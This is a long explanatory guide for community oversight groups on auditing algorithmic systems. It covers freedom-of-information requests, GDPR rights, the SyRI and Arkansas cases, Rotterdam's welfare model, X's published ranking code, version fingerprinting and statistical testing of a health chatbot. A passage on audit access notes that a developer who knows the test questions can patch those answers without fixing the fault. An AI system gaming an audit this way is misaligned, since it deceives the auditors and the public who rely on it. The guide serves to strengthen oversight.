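The inventory is weakest on the systems that affect people most. Agencies have to describe testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses, but Brookings found some of this information missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation. The Trump administration also narrowed the category to uses that form "the principal basis" for a decision, so an agency can argue that a model that only advises staff falls outside it. Brookings identified 32 uses that lost their high-risk label between 2024 and 2025, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department.

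An entry is a useful lead for a group because it gives the system's name, the office responsible and often a contact address. A missing entry does not prove that no system is in use, as the Breda case shows.

### Requests for documents

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a public body for documents it holds. British bodies normally have 20 working days to answer, and Dutch ones have four weeks, which they can extend by two.

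Bagchi asked ten Dutch cities for their impact assessments and bias analyses of fraud-detection and risk-profiling algorithms. Only Nijmegen sent its documents on time. Amsterdam and Utrecht were three to four months late, but volunteered information about relevant algorithms that the request had not covered. Rotterdam ignored both the request and a formal warning, then quietly published some documents seven months after the request. Breda and The Hague had sent nothing after more than six months. She eventually obtained documents on 11 algorithms from four cities.

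A reply with no documents can still be informative. Eindhoven first wanted to suspend the request because it was too extensive. A month later it replied that it used no such algorithms, and Bagchi wondered what it had based its first answer on. Tilburg had thirteen algorithms in the register but no data protection impact assessment for the processes that used them. European law requires one when the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, so the next step is to ask Tilburg why it thought none was needed.

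Officials often write more frankly in internal documents than in register entries. Notes on DIAfragma, an Amsterdam anti-poverty project, record that staff were still looking for a legal basis and saw themselves as ahead of the legislators. Requests for documents occasionally produce far more, as when Rotterdam disclosed the files of its welfare fraud model.

Amnesty International had a harder time in Denmark, where it investigated the welfare agency's fraud algorithms between 2022 and 2024. The agency supplied redacted design documents but refused full access to code and data, arguing that the data was too sensitive and that fraudsters could exploit the details. Amnesty also asked for outcomes by demographic group to test for discrimination, but the agency said that it did not hold the demographic data and that it continually overwrote its records of high-risk cases. The redacted documents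 still showed that one model scored people's "foreign affiliation", as GIJN's *How We Did It* describes. Danish authorities dispute parts of Amnesty's findings.

A group's first letter should ask the operator to keep its records, even if the group isn't yet ready to say what else it wants, because a later request can't recover records that have been overwritten. Public records laws generally cover only documents that already exist, so it helps to name the document likely to contain a fact as well as the fact itself.

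| Ask for | What to specify | What a group can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The proposal that led to the system | Check whether the system does the job officials adopted it for |
| Inputs | Every data field and its source | Look for outdated data and stand-ins for nationality or disability |
| Threshold | The score that triggers action, and who chose it | Question how many people face a review |
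| Version history | Dates of retraining and changes in settings | Compare changes with jumps in complaints |
| Error rates | Numbers flagged, upheld and rejected, by month and group | Calculate the share of wrong flags |
| Contract | Price, audit rights and secrecy clauses | Find out who can release the rest |
| Complaints | Numbers, subjects and outcomes, including appeals | Find faults that testing missed |
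| Earlier audits | Impact assessments, fairness tests and internal reviews | See whether the operator acted on warnings |

The request for error rates should ask for numbers of people, because an accuracy percentage can mislead. mySociety's *What do we need to better understand government use of AI?* points out that "98% accurate" means little unless readers know which mistakes make up the other 2% and who suffers them. The imaginary benefits screen described earlier gets 897 of 1,000 applications right, so its provider could truthfully call it 90% accurate, even though four in five of its flags are wrong. A screen that flagged nobody would be 97% accurate on the same applications but would catch no faults.

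Asking for everything in the table at once makes a refusal more likely. A British government department can turn down a request if finding the information would cost more than £600, or 24 hours of work under the rules. A group could start by requesting the latest impact assessment and one year of monthly counts, then use those to ask for more. If the department refuses on grounds of crime prevention or commercial secrecy, the group can ask for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner, though this adds months.

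Sometimes someone else already has the documents. Amnesty began with ones that the newsroom Lighthouse Reports had obtained. mySociety lists procurement notices and court cases among the other places to find details. Evidence is harder to get from private companies, because freedom of information laws rarely cover them. The Brooklyn tenants, for example, could not have used a freedom of information request to make their landlord explain his face recognition system.

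### Rights to one's own data

European data protection law does apply to private companies. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds on them. The organisation must normally reply within a month, free of charge, but can take two more months if the request is complex. The reply may expose a simple error. Bagchi gives the example of someone who once had too much money to qualify for a benefit but now qualifies. If the city has not updated its records, an algorithm will turn that person down.

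Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Companies can still make them where a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then demand human review and contest the result. National law can also permit them. Someone subject to such a decision can use Article 15 to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

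In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified what companies must tell people about automated decisions, in a case against the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the credit-rating company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the customer can understand. A complex formula is not enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

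The word "solely" weakens these rights considerably. Software did not make the decision alone in any of the 11 cases that Bagchi examined, and a DWP employee likewise decides on each advance. But in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A group should therefore ask how often staff depart from the software's recommendation. If they almost never do, the group has a decent argument that Article 22 applies. The argument is weaker in Britain, where courts need not follow recent EU rulings. People there have a similar right of access, but an agency can withhold personal data if releasing it would hinder the prevention of crime.

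Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly closes this gap, because it also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Someone adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the operator to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act counts many systems used in welfare, hiring and credit as high-risk. However, the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some, August 2028. A lawyer could argue that Article 86 already applies because it is in a different part of the Act, but an operator could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect. A group can cite the article now but may not get an answer before December 2027.

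### Pooling individual requests

One person's file rarely reveals a pattern. mySociety describes 20 domestic violence charities that each reported one instance of a new trend. They could see that the problem was recurring and find a possible solution only by looking at the cases together. Requests for personal data can reveal patterns in the same way if everyone sends the same letter and agrees to share the answers.

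Suppose 80 benefit claimants do this, 40 of them under 30, and find that eight of the younger group were sent for review, compared with five of the older group. If the system treated both ages alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, more than half the time. Now suppose 400 claimants do this, 200 of them under 30, and find 40 reviews in the younger group and 24 in the older group. This would be much stronger evidence of different treatment, because chance would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 25.

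Even 400 replies can mislead, because people who had trouble are more likely to join. This inflates the review rate in both age groups. It distorts the comparison between them only if the effect is stronger in one group, for example if younger claimants join mainly after a bad experience while older ones join out of general interest. Recruiting everyone who visits an advice centre in a given month reduces this bias more than appealing for victims online.

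Claimants may also be afraid to take part. Amnesty struggled to find Danes willing to talk about being investigated for fraud because many feared reprisals from the authorities. An advice organisation that people trust could collect the replies, remove names and give the group only the columns it needs.

Companies may answer such requests only in part. Uber and Ola did this with ride-hailing drivers from Britain and Portugal, who took them to court with the support of the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. In 2023, years after the drivers first asked for their data, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with them and ordered the companies to disclose more about their automated decisions.

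### Clauses in the contract

An operator can't release information its supplier never gave it, and the supplier may also keep information confidential. When Amnesty asked NNIT, a company that develops the Danish fraud algorithms, about its contracts, NNIT cited confidentiality. Contractors are also common in the US, where Brookings found them involved in 72% of the federal AI systems that were in full operation and whose origin the agency had disclosed.

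Before signing a contract, the buyer can require the supplier to hand over test results, keep logs for a set number of years, announce every new version and admit independent auditors. It can also bar the supplier from treating error rates as a trade secret. Amsterdam published standard clauses of this kind in 2020, and the European Commission has since supported model clauses for public buyers across the EU. A supplier has much more reason to accept such terms while it is seeking the contract than two years later. A group that missed the purchase should therefore find out when the contract comes up for renewal.

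The oversight group doesn't sign the contract, so it usually can't enforce it. An operator embarrassed by its own system may never use its audit rights, so a council should also publicly commit to using them, for example once a year. Contract clauses don't help with software that an agency builds itself, like DWP's Advances model.

### Data from large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the most useful law for people who depend on a social network or search engine to find news. Article 40 gives approved researchers access to internal data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be studying risks to society as a whole, such as threats to elections or public health, or ways to reduce those risks.

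A group of users cannot apply alone, because the researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. A national regulator reviews each application before the platform receives it, so the group will probably wait months. But the group can take its question to a university and offer something researchers lack, such as a few hundred users willing to record what the platform shows them.

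The law also covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and the number of views they receive. Researchers at non-profit organisations can request this data without holding a university position. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Going to court

Going to court is the slowest and most expensive route, but a court can hold an operator's secrecy against it. The leading example is the Dutch case on SyRI, a system that combined government records on matters such as taxes, benefits, housing and debts to pick out people for fraud investigation. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state in 2018. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

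On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they could not check the state's description of how SyRI worked because the state had not provided verifiable information. They found that the law had too few safeguards to make up for this. The state did not appeal.

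The claimants had to show that SyRI interfered with people's private lives, and the state then had to justify the interference. They did not have to show that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, which would have been almost impossible without access to the model. A group that has received only refusals should therefore keep them all, with dates and reasons, because they may become its best evidence.

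The ruling has limits as a precedent because it came from a lower court in one country and concerned a law that allowed very broad use of personal data. A Dutch claimant can appeal against an individual benefit decision in the administrative courts, but a group challenging the system itself has to go to the civil courts. The SyRI claimants won after nearly two years and the system ended, but they never saw its risk model.

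## Examining the code and the model

A group that gets further than the SyRI claimants did may receive a folder of program files, a model file, a spreadsheet of past cases and some manuals. Most members won't be able to read the code, and they don't have to if they have a programmer who answers to them and know which of their questions they can answer from the files.

### What reading the code can establish

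Suppose a council offers a grant to people with savings of £6,000 or less, but the programmer typed "less than £6,000". Someone with exactly £6,000 would be wrongly refused. An auditor who compares the code with the written rule could spot this in minutes. Outside testers would probably miss it. If they submitted 500 applications, with savings chosen at random from whole numbers of pounds up to £20,000, the chance of including one with exactly £6,000 would be about 2.5%.

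*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) explains that reading code without running it reveals what data a program takes in, what outputs it can produce and where it treats one input differently from another. The auditor can then test a few cases around each of those points instead of thousands at random.

Auditors who read the code can list its inputs, check whether it carries out a written rule correctly, and find out whether it uses a forbidden variable such as nationality. Lay members can do much of this work once the programmer has described the inputs in ordinary words. A claimant might know, for example, that the office often records the wrong date for a change of address, which matters if the program uses that date.

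An auditor who finds a forbidden variable in the code has to trace whether it affects the result. Kroll and colleagues point out that a hiring program might take in applicants' gender only to compile statistics. The absence of a forbidden variable, in turn, does not prove that a model treats groups equally, as the nationality gap in DWP's Advances model showed.

### The Arkansas home-care case

In 2016 Arkansas began using software to decide how many hours of home care disabled people receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgment. Now an assessor asked a long list of questions, and the software used about 60 of the answers, such as those about weight loss and ventilator use, to place each person in a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours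 a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018.

Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients sued over the cuts with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas. The litigation forced the state and its suppliers to explain how the software turned answers into hours, which exposed two errors. The supplier had installed a version that ignored problems related to diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy wrongly, so hundreds of people got the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

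Nobody had carried out a formal code audit, but one could have found both faults before anyone lost care. The software did not follow its designers' method, and comparing the two was enough to prove the mistake. Without that comparison, the state could have said that the new method was meant to give some people fewer hours.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the software to cut the claimants' hours. A county judge struck down the underlying rule in 2018 because the department had not given the public proper notice of it, so the department would have lost even if the software had no errors. Even after fixing the two errors, a programmer could not tell from the code whether 32 hours a week is enough for someone who needs help getting out of bed.

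### A learned model in Rotterdam

Unlike the Arkansas software, which followed rules written by people, Rotterdam's welfare fraud model learned its rules from past investigations, so examining it took more than reading the code. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the training data, the model file and the code, and published their findings in March 2023. The city had used the model between 2017 and 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients a year for possible investigation.

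The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, command of Dutch and caseworkers' opinions of the people they dealt with. The code showed how the city had prepared this information, including a flaw that people can object to without knowing mathematics. The city reduced some written comments to a yes or no, depending on whether the caseworker had written anything, so praise counted the same as criticism.

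It was much harder to see how strongly gender or poor Dutch affected the score. The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree was a series of yes-or-no questions about a person that ended in a number, and the model combined the 500 numbers into one score. One tree might use language only for people who lived alone, and another only for people with children, so no single line in the file gave the effect of poor Dutch.

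The reporters therefore ran the model, changing one characteristic of a profile at a time and comparing the scores. Being a woman, having children and struggling with Dutch all raised the score. They needed the model file for this, because the code alone would have let them train a model but not run the one Rotterdam used. The training data, which described more than 12,000 earlier investigations, helped them build realistic profiles and see whom the city had investigated.

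Even with all these files, the experiment measured only scores. The reporters would have needed other records to find out how many mothers the city had investigated for no good reason and what happened to them. Cities can also choose a type of model that is easier to examine, as Amsterdam later did for its own welfare screening.

### The limits of source code

No inspection of code or weights can prove that a system has no hidden behaviour. Experts can miss serious faults even in ordinary code that anyone may read. Heartbleed was a security flaw in software that protected much of the internet. According to Kroll and colleagues, it came from a common programming mistake but went unnoticed in public code for two years, and the best automated tools of the time failed to find it.

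Code also doesn't show what data a system will receive. One Arkansas assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because they were an amputee. Even error-free software would have calculated that person's care hours from a misleading answer.

The operator may also have made a decision with a different program from the published one, or used the published one dishonestly. Kroll and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a lottery. Suppose an agency publishes software that gives every applicant a random number and awards places to those with the lowest numbers. The code is short and fair. But an official could run it repeatedly until a friend wins, and nobody could detect this by reading the code, because each run produces different winners who all look legitimate. With 50 places and 1,000 applicants, the friend has a 5% chance in a single run. In 60 runs, which might take a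 computer a few seconds, the friend's chance of winning at least once is about 95%.

The agency can prevent this by committing to its list of applicants and then rolling dice in public to choose a seed, the starting number from which a computer can calculate all its "random" numbers. Anyone with the list, the seed and the code can then rerun the lottery and should get the same winners. Kroll and colleagues use this idea to redesign the American lottery for diversity visas. They argue more generally that agencies should build systems that let them prove they applied one fixed rule to everyone, and that this often protects people better than publishing code.

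The law professor Pauline Kim doubts that such tools can deal with discrimination. In her reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), she argues that bias often comes from society rather than the code, so even a carefully designed system may reproduce old prejudices. She concludes that only actual outcomes can show whether a system has discriminatory effects.

Kim has the better argument on discrimination, because a model trained on lopsided investigations can apply one rule to every claimant and still discriminate. Kroll and colleagues themselves accept that a consistently applied rule can be a bad one. But Kim's method could miss an official who quietly exempts three friends from review, since this would hardly change the average for any group. Requiring the agency to prove that it applied one rule to every case would expose the favour.

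### What X published

The social network X has published its ranking code several times since 2023, which makes it a good test of how much people can learn about a system from its code. Many people depend on X for news, and few know why they see the posts they do.

Twitter, now X, first released code for its recommendation algorithm on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined it for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter published the code for training its ranking models but not the trained models or the data, which it could not have released without violating users' privacy. It also withheld most of the code for training the models that detect posts that violate its policies. Platforms increasingly use such models to reduce the reach of borderline posts without telling anyone. Narayanan concluded that outsiders couldn't use the code to find out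 why Twitter had recommended a particular tweet to a particular person.

He thought the most important disclosure was the formula for ranking tweets, which was not in the code at all. Twitter stored it separately because it changed the numbers often, and had to publish it separately too. Models first predict how likely a user is to respond to a tweet in various ways, such as liking, retweeting or replying. The formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

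score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a retweet × chance of a retweet) + …

Staff choose the weights in this formula, unlike the weights inside a model, which come from training. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), a reply that got a response from the tweet's author was worth 75 retweets. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of retweeting tweet A and a 1% chance of writing a reply to tweet B that its author answers. If a retweet has a weight of 1 and nothing else counts, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.75, so B ranks higher even though the user is far less likely to respond to it. Anyone can see from these weights that Twitter favoured conversations, but Twitter had already changed the published figures once by the time Narayanan wrote.

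The code showed that the formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by a factor of two to four. This did not necessarily increase their audience by the same factor, because reach depends on how users react to a tweet and how the system responds to those reactions. Only Twitter could measure the effect, by experiment.

In January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to publish all the code that selects posts and advertisements, and to do so again every four weeks. X released new code on 20 January. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reported that X had replaced its hand-written ranking factors with a model derived from Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. The new model predicts 15 responses, including replying, sharing, blocking the author and reporting the post. The code also showed that X lowers the scores of additional posts by an author already in the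 feed.

But X left out the trained model, the training data, everything about advertisements and the weights in the ranking formula. It had published those weights in 2023 but now withheld them "for security reasons", Engadget reports. Without them, nobody can tell which tweet ranks first in the example above. B ranks first if an answered reply has a weight of 75, but A does if the weight is 10. X also said in its notes that the published code was representative of the internal model apart from "specific scaling optimizations", so the two were not identical.

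Researchers who spoke to Engadget criticized the code release. John Thickstun of Cornell University called the code "redacted" and said it gave a pretence of transparency, since nobody could really use it for an audit. He also said that users who were already posting advice on how to reach more people could not possibly have learned it from the release. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz noted that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever else its developers do.

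*Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, includes a comment arguing that Musk does not need programmers to write his political views into the algorithm. According to the comment, populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of reactions by provoking anger, and the model has learned to associate anger with keeping people on the platform. Researchers can't test this claim with the published code alone. They would need the trained model or a large record of what users saw.

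Later releases filled some of the gaps. The notes to xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026) describe a 15 May update that added components for advertisements and a small trained model, which xAI calls "mini", so outsiders could run the whole process for the first time. This partly answers Lazzaroni's complaint, but the small model's rankings may not match those of the full model that serves users. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that in August X published ranking code that included its filter for problematic content, an area that Twitter had mostly withheld in 2023.

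Between these two releases, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) notes that earlier offers of this kind fell short. The reviewers would matter more than the extra code. A user who wants to know why X showed them a post needs the full model, the current weights, and some assurance that X really uses them. Published code cannot provide that assurance, but people with access to X's servers could.

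### Checking that the audited version still runs

An operator can replace a system the day after an audit. To detect this, an auditor can take a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the files. A free program calculates this short string of characters from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. For practical purposes, nobody can make a different file with the same fingerprint.

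A version check works like this:

1. The auditor lists everything that could change the system's output, including the program, the model file, the threshold, other settings and the versions of any software it relies on. For a chatbot, the list includes the operator's standing instructions.
2. The auditor calculates a fingerprint for each file on the list and keeps copies of the files, or has a third party keep them.
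3. The group publishes the fingerprints and the date somewhere the operator can't alter them, such as a newspaper notice.
4. Some months later, an independent person calculates the fingerprints of the files on the live system.
5. Anyone can compare the new strings with the published ones. If they match, the files are the same. If one differs, someone has changed that file, and the operator has to explain why.

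The operator may object that some of the files are secret. A fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents of a large file, but an outsider could work out the contents of a short one, such as a threshold between 1 and 100, by calculating the fingerprint of every likely value. Kroll and colleagues describe a safer form called a cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a sealed envelope. The operator calculates the published string from the file and a long random key, and keeps the file and key secret. If a court later orders the operator to hand them over, anyone can check that they produce the published string. An agency could use this to prove in 2028 which rule it had in 2026, without ever having published the rule. If the agency claims to have lost the key, Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could assume the worst about the file's contents.

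A bad system that hasn't changed will still produce matching fingerprints. The fingerprints also don't cover incoming data or what staff do with the results. If the operator calculates the new fingerprints itself, it can use an old copy while a different version handles the claims, so step 4 needs an independent person, preferably one who arrives unannounced. Auditors read source code, but many computers run a translated version of it, which has a different fingerprint. The auditor should therefore translate the examined code and fingerprint the result.

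A changed fingerprint doesn't prove misconduct. DWP's promised retraining of the Advances model, for example, would change the model file. The group should expect a new fingerprint after each retraining, along with the date and reason for it. This is impractical for systems that learn from every decision because, as Kroll and colleagues observe, anything disclosed about such a system is immediately out of date.

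A replay can provide evidence about individual decisions. The group picks past cases at random, the auditor runs them through the saved copy of the system, and they compare the results with the scores on file. If the operator had secretly used another version that changed the score in one case out of 50, a replay of 100 cases would have an 87% chance of including at least one such case. This works only if no one has falsified the records, since someone who can edit the log can make the scores match.

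Kroll and colleagues propose a stronger check called a zero-knowledge proof. It lets an agency prove mathematically that a particular rule, applied to particular data, produced the recorded decision, without revealing either. An agency would need to build this into the system, so the time to ask for it is before a purchase. The proof would not show that the rule was fair or that the data was accurate.

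### How much access an auditor needs

Code has many limits as evidence, and researchers and professional auditors disagree about whether an auditor would do better to ignore it and look only at the system's inputs and outputs.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than sending a system queries and studying its answers. Testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. With queries alone, they also can't examine parts of the system separately, for example to learn whether a chatbot is safe in itself or only has a filter that blocks its worst answers. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

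With full access to a model's weights, auditors can search much more efficiently for inputs that cause failures. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it has harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues call this white-box access. They also want auditors to have documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results, because a fault may begin with a decision made long before the model existed.

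Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm auditing company, argues in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, that auditors don't need to see inside a system. She says an auditor's job is to decide whether the system harms people. Finding out why is a job for the engineers who repair it, and an auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find faults that are easy to fix. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't care how it reasons, and she considers most explanations of algorithms to be nonsense. She also rejects the claim that auditors have to guess at inputs. She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated actual people.

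The two sides seem to have different systems in mind. Casper and colleagues worry a great deal about large general-purpose models, which might fail in a situation nobody has recorded yet. O'Neil's approach suits systems that have already judged thousands of people, such as those that screen people for benefits. With that kind of system, a group would usually learn more from a full year of outcomes than from the source code.

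But O'Neil's method also requires the operator to give access to its records, which exist only after the system has affected people. She may also separate harm from its cause too sharply. The Arkansas claimants could see that they had lost hours of care, but they needed to know how the software worked to prove that some of those cuts were mistakes.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model. Many different models could share the same training data, training description or basic design, so none of these shows how the deployed system behaves. They class the recommendation code that X released in 2023 as a model "skeleton", meaning the design without the weights. The code showed that about half of the posts in a user's feed come from accounts the user follows. It can also reveal obvious flaws,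 but it can't show whether the system complies with a rule.

To decide how much more access to give auditors, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor first expresses the requirement as a number, g, that must not exceed zero. For example, if a rule says that the shares of younger and older claimants sent for review may not differ by more than 5 percentage points, g is the difference between the two shares minus 5. The auditor also decides how much risk of a wrong verdict is acceptable and what to presume if the evidence is inconclusive.

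The presumption can determine the result. Suppose an auditor has records on 400 younger claimants, 60 of whom had a review, and 400 older claimants, 32 of whom did. The shares are 15% and 8%, a difference of 7 points, so g is 2 in this sample. But allowing for chance, the true difference could easily be anywhere from about 3 to 11 points. Because that range extends to both sides of the 5-point limit, an auditor who presumes that the system complies has to pass it, and one who presumes the opposite has to fail it.

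If an auditor presumes that an operator is complying, the operator gains by releasing as little data as possible, because the auditor then can't prove a breach. If the auditor presumes a breach, the operator has to release enough data to clear itself. Cen and Alur see this problem in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent bias audit of hiring software every year. The rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify which presumption applies, so employers may have a reason to hand over very little.

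Once the auditor has settled the question and the presumption, they can see more clearly which evidence could provide an answer. To compare review rates, an auditor needs only queries and a realistic set of claimants, or good records of past cases, but answering other questions requires more.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the system use a forbidden variable? | The code and the list of inputs |
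| Does the software follow the written rule? | The code and the rule |
| Does it flag one group more often? | Queries with realistic cases, or records of outcomes |
| Why does it flag that group more often? | The model file and training data |
| Did the developer know about the problem? | Internal tests and correspondence |
| Is the audited version still in use? | Fingerprints taken from the live system |

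A group could negotiate access in stages. It might start with data on outcomes and the right to query the system, under an agreement that its auditor would get the model file and training data if a gap exceeded a certain size. The operator would then have to reveal its most sensitive material only if there were signs of a problem.

The burden of proof should fall on whoever can most easily produce the evidence. A department like DWP holds all the records and can easily test its own model, so it is reasonable to make it prove that its system complies. A small charity that uses software from a large company may know no more about it than its clients do. In that case the supplier should have to provide the proof.

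## Testing the system from outside

A group with no access to code or records can use a system as a member of the public would and record what happens. Cen and Alur consider this the minimum any auditor should be able to do. The method suits systems that anyone can use, such as chatbots, search engines and job sites, but not a benefits model like DWP's, because a group could send it a test case only by making a false claim, which may be a crime. People who depend on such a system can instead pool records of how it has treated them, as delivery workers and drivers have done with their pay.

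### Turning a worry into a count

Suppose a health service runs a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, and members of an oversight group complain that it "doesn't understand people like us". Nobody can test that complaint as it stands, but when the members discuss it, several say they learned English as adults and fear the chatbot will miss an emergency described in imperfect English. The group can test this by counting how often the chatbot fails to tell people to call an ambulance when the symptoms they describe need one.

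The members then write the cases, which might be 100 messages in fluent English about emergencies such as crushing chest pain, and ask a doctor to confirm that each one needs an ambulance. Members who learned English late then rewrite every message in their own way, keeping the symptoms, the person's age and everything else the same. Only the wording has changed, so a consistent difference in the replies must come from it. Researchers test hiring software in a similar way. *All Eyes on the Ranker* describes a study in which Wilson and Caliskan changed only the names on identical CVs to see whether a ranking system favoured some ethnic groups or one gender. A group can try this on a news feed too, although a feed also reacts to the user's past activity. The tool in *Why am I seeing this* (2024) lets ordinary web users test how their personal attributes affect the content that a site recommends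 to them.

The group should add some messages about minor complaints. Otherwise a chatbot that told everyone to call an ambulance would get full marks.

A chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, so the group should send each message several times, in a new conversation each time. If a message gets a bad reply 10% of the time, three attempts have a 27% chance of exposing the problem and ten have a 65% chance. The group has to decide beforehand how to count mixed results. For emergencies, it could reasonably count a message as failed if any of three replies leaves out the advice to call an ambulance. The group also needs many different messages, because sending 20 messages 15 times each produces 300 replies but covers only 20 situations.

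It also helps to send the fluent and rewritten messages in random order, so that an update halfway through the test affects both kinds alike. For each message, testers should save the date, the exact wording and the whole reply.

Two people then score every reply separately, without knowing which version of the message prompted it. Otherwise, a scorer who expects the chatbot to fail immigrants might judge a vague reply more harshly. The scorers need a written rule for scoring borderline replies, such as "seek medical advice urgently". Sending 200 messages three times each produces 600 replies, which would take each scorer ten hours to read at a minute per reply.

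The group should check how often the two scorers agree, but a simple percentage can overstate their agreement. If each scorer marked a random 10% of replies as failures, they would still agree on 82%. Statisticians therefore use a measure called kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the scorers agree on 94% of replies, kappa is (94 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.67, which is two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A low kappa often means that the rule is unclear, and rewriting it and scoring again is better than arguing about individual replies.

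Suppose the chatbot fails on 12 of the 100 fluent messages and 22 of the 100 rewritten ones. The group should publish each count with an interval, the range of true failure rates reasonably compatible with it. A free online calculator gives 95% intervals of about 7% to 20% for the fluent messages and 15% to 31% for the rewritten ones. The intervals overlap, so the provider might say the difference is just chance.

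Comparing the two versions within each pair is better. Suppose both versions failed in 8 pairs, only the rewritten version failed in 14, and only the fluent version failed in 4. If wording made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one that failed in each of the 18 pairs with one failure, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen only about 3 times in 100. This is fairly strong evidence that the chatbot serves people with imperfect English worse.

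The gap would be much weaker evidence if the group had also compared men with women, old with young and so on, and reported only the biggest difference. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The group should therefore name its main question before it starts, and treat any other surprising gap as a reason for a new test.

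### How many tests are enough

A test may find no failures, just as a surgeon may not yet have seen a particular complication in any patient. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a simple rule for such cases. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, its probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, explains where the 3 comes from. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

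(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, a group can say the failure rate is probably below 1%, because a system that failed more often would rarely get through 300 tests without a mistake.

| Random tests, all clean | Failure rate is probably below | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
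|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Some calculators give a slightly higher limit, about 1.2% for 300 clean tests. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that its software leaves a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above the limit, while the rule of three leaves 5%. A group can report either limit if it says which method it used. If one of the 300 tests fails, the limit with a 5% chance rises to about 1.6%. A group can't claim 1% if it discards that result and repeats the tests until it gets a clean run.

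The rule applies only if the test questions are drawn at random from the messages people really send. If members invent 300 questions and the chatbot answers them all well, the result covers only questions like theirs, and the public may ask very different ones. A group without records of past messages could ask visitors to an advice centre to write down the last health question they had.

Finding rare failures takes far more tests. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 replies, 300 tests have only a 3% chance of catching it. The group would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it every time would then be 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. A program could send that many messages if the operator allowed it, but reading the replies at a minute each would take 500 hours.

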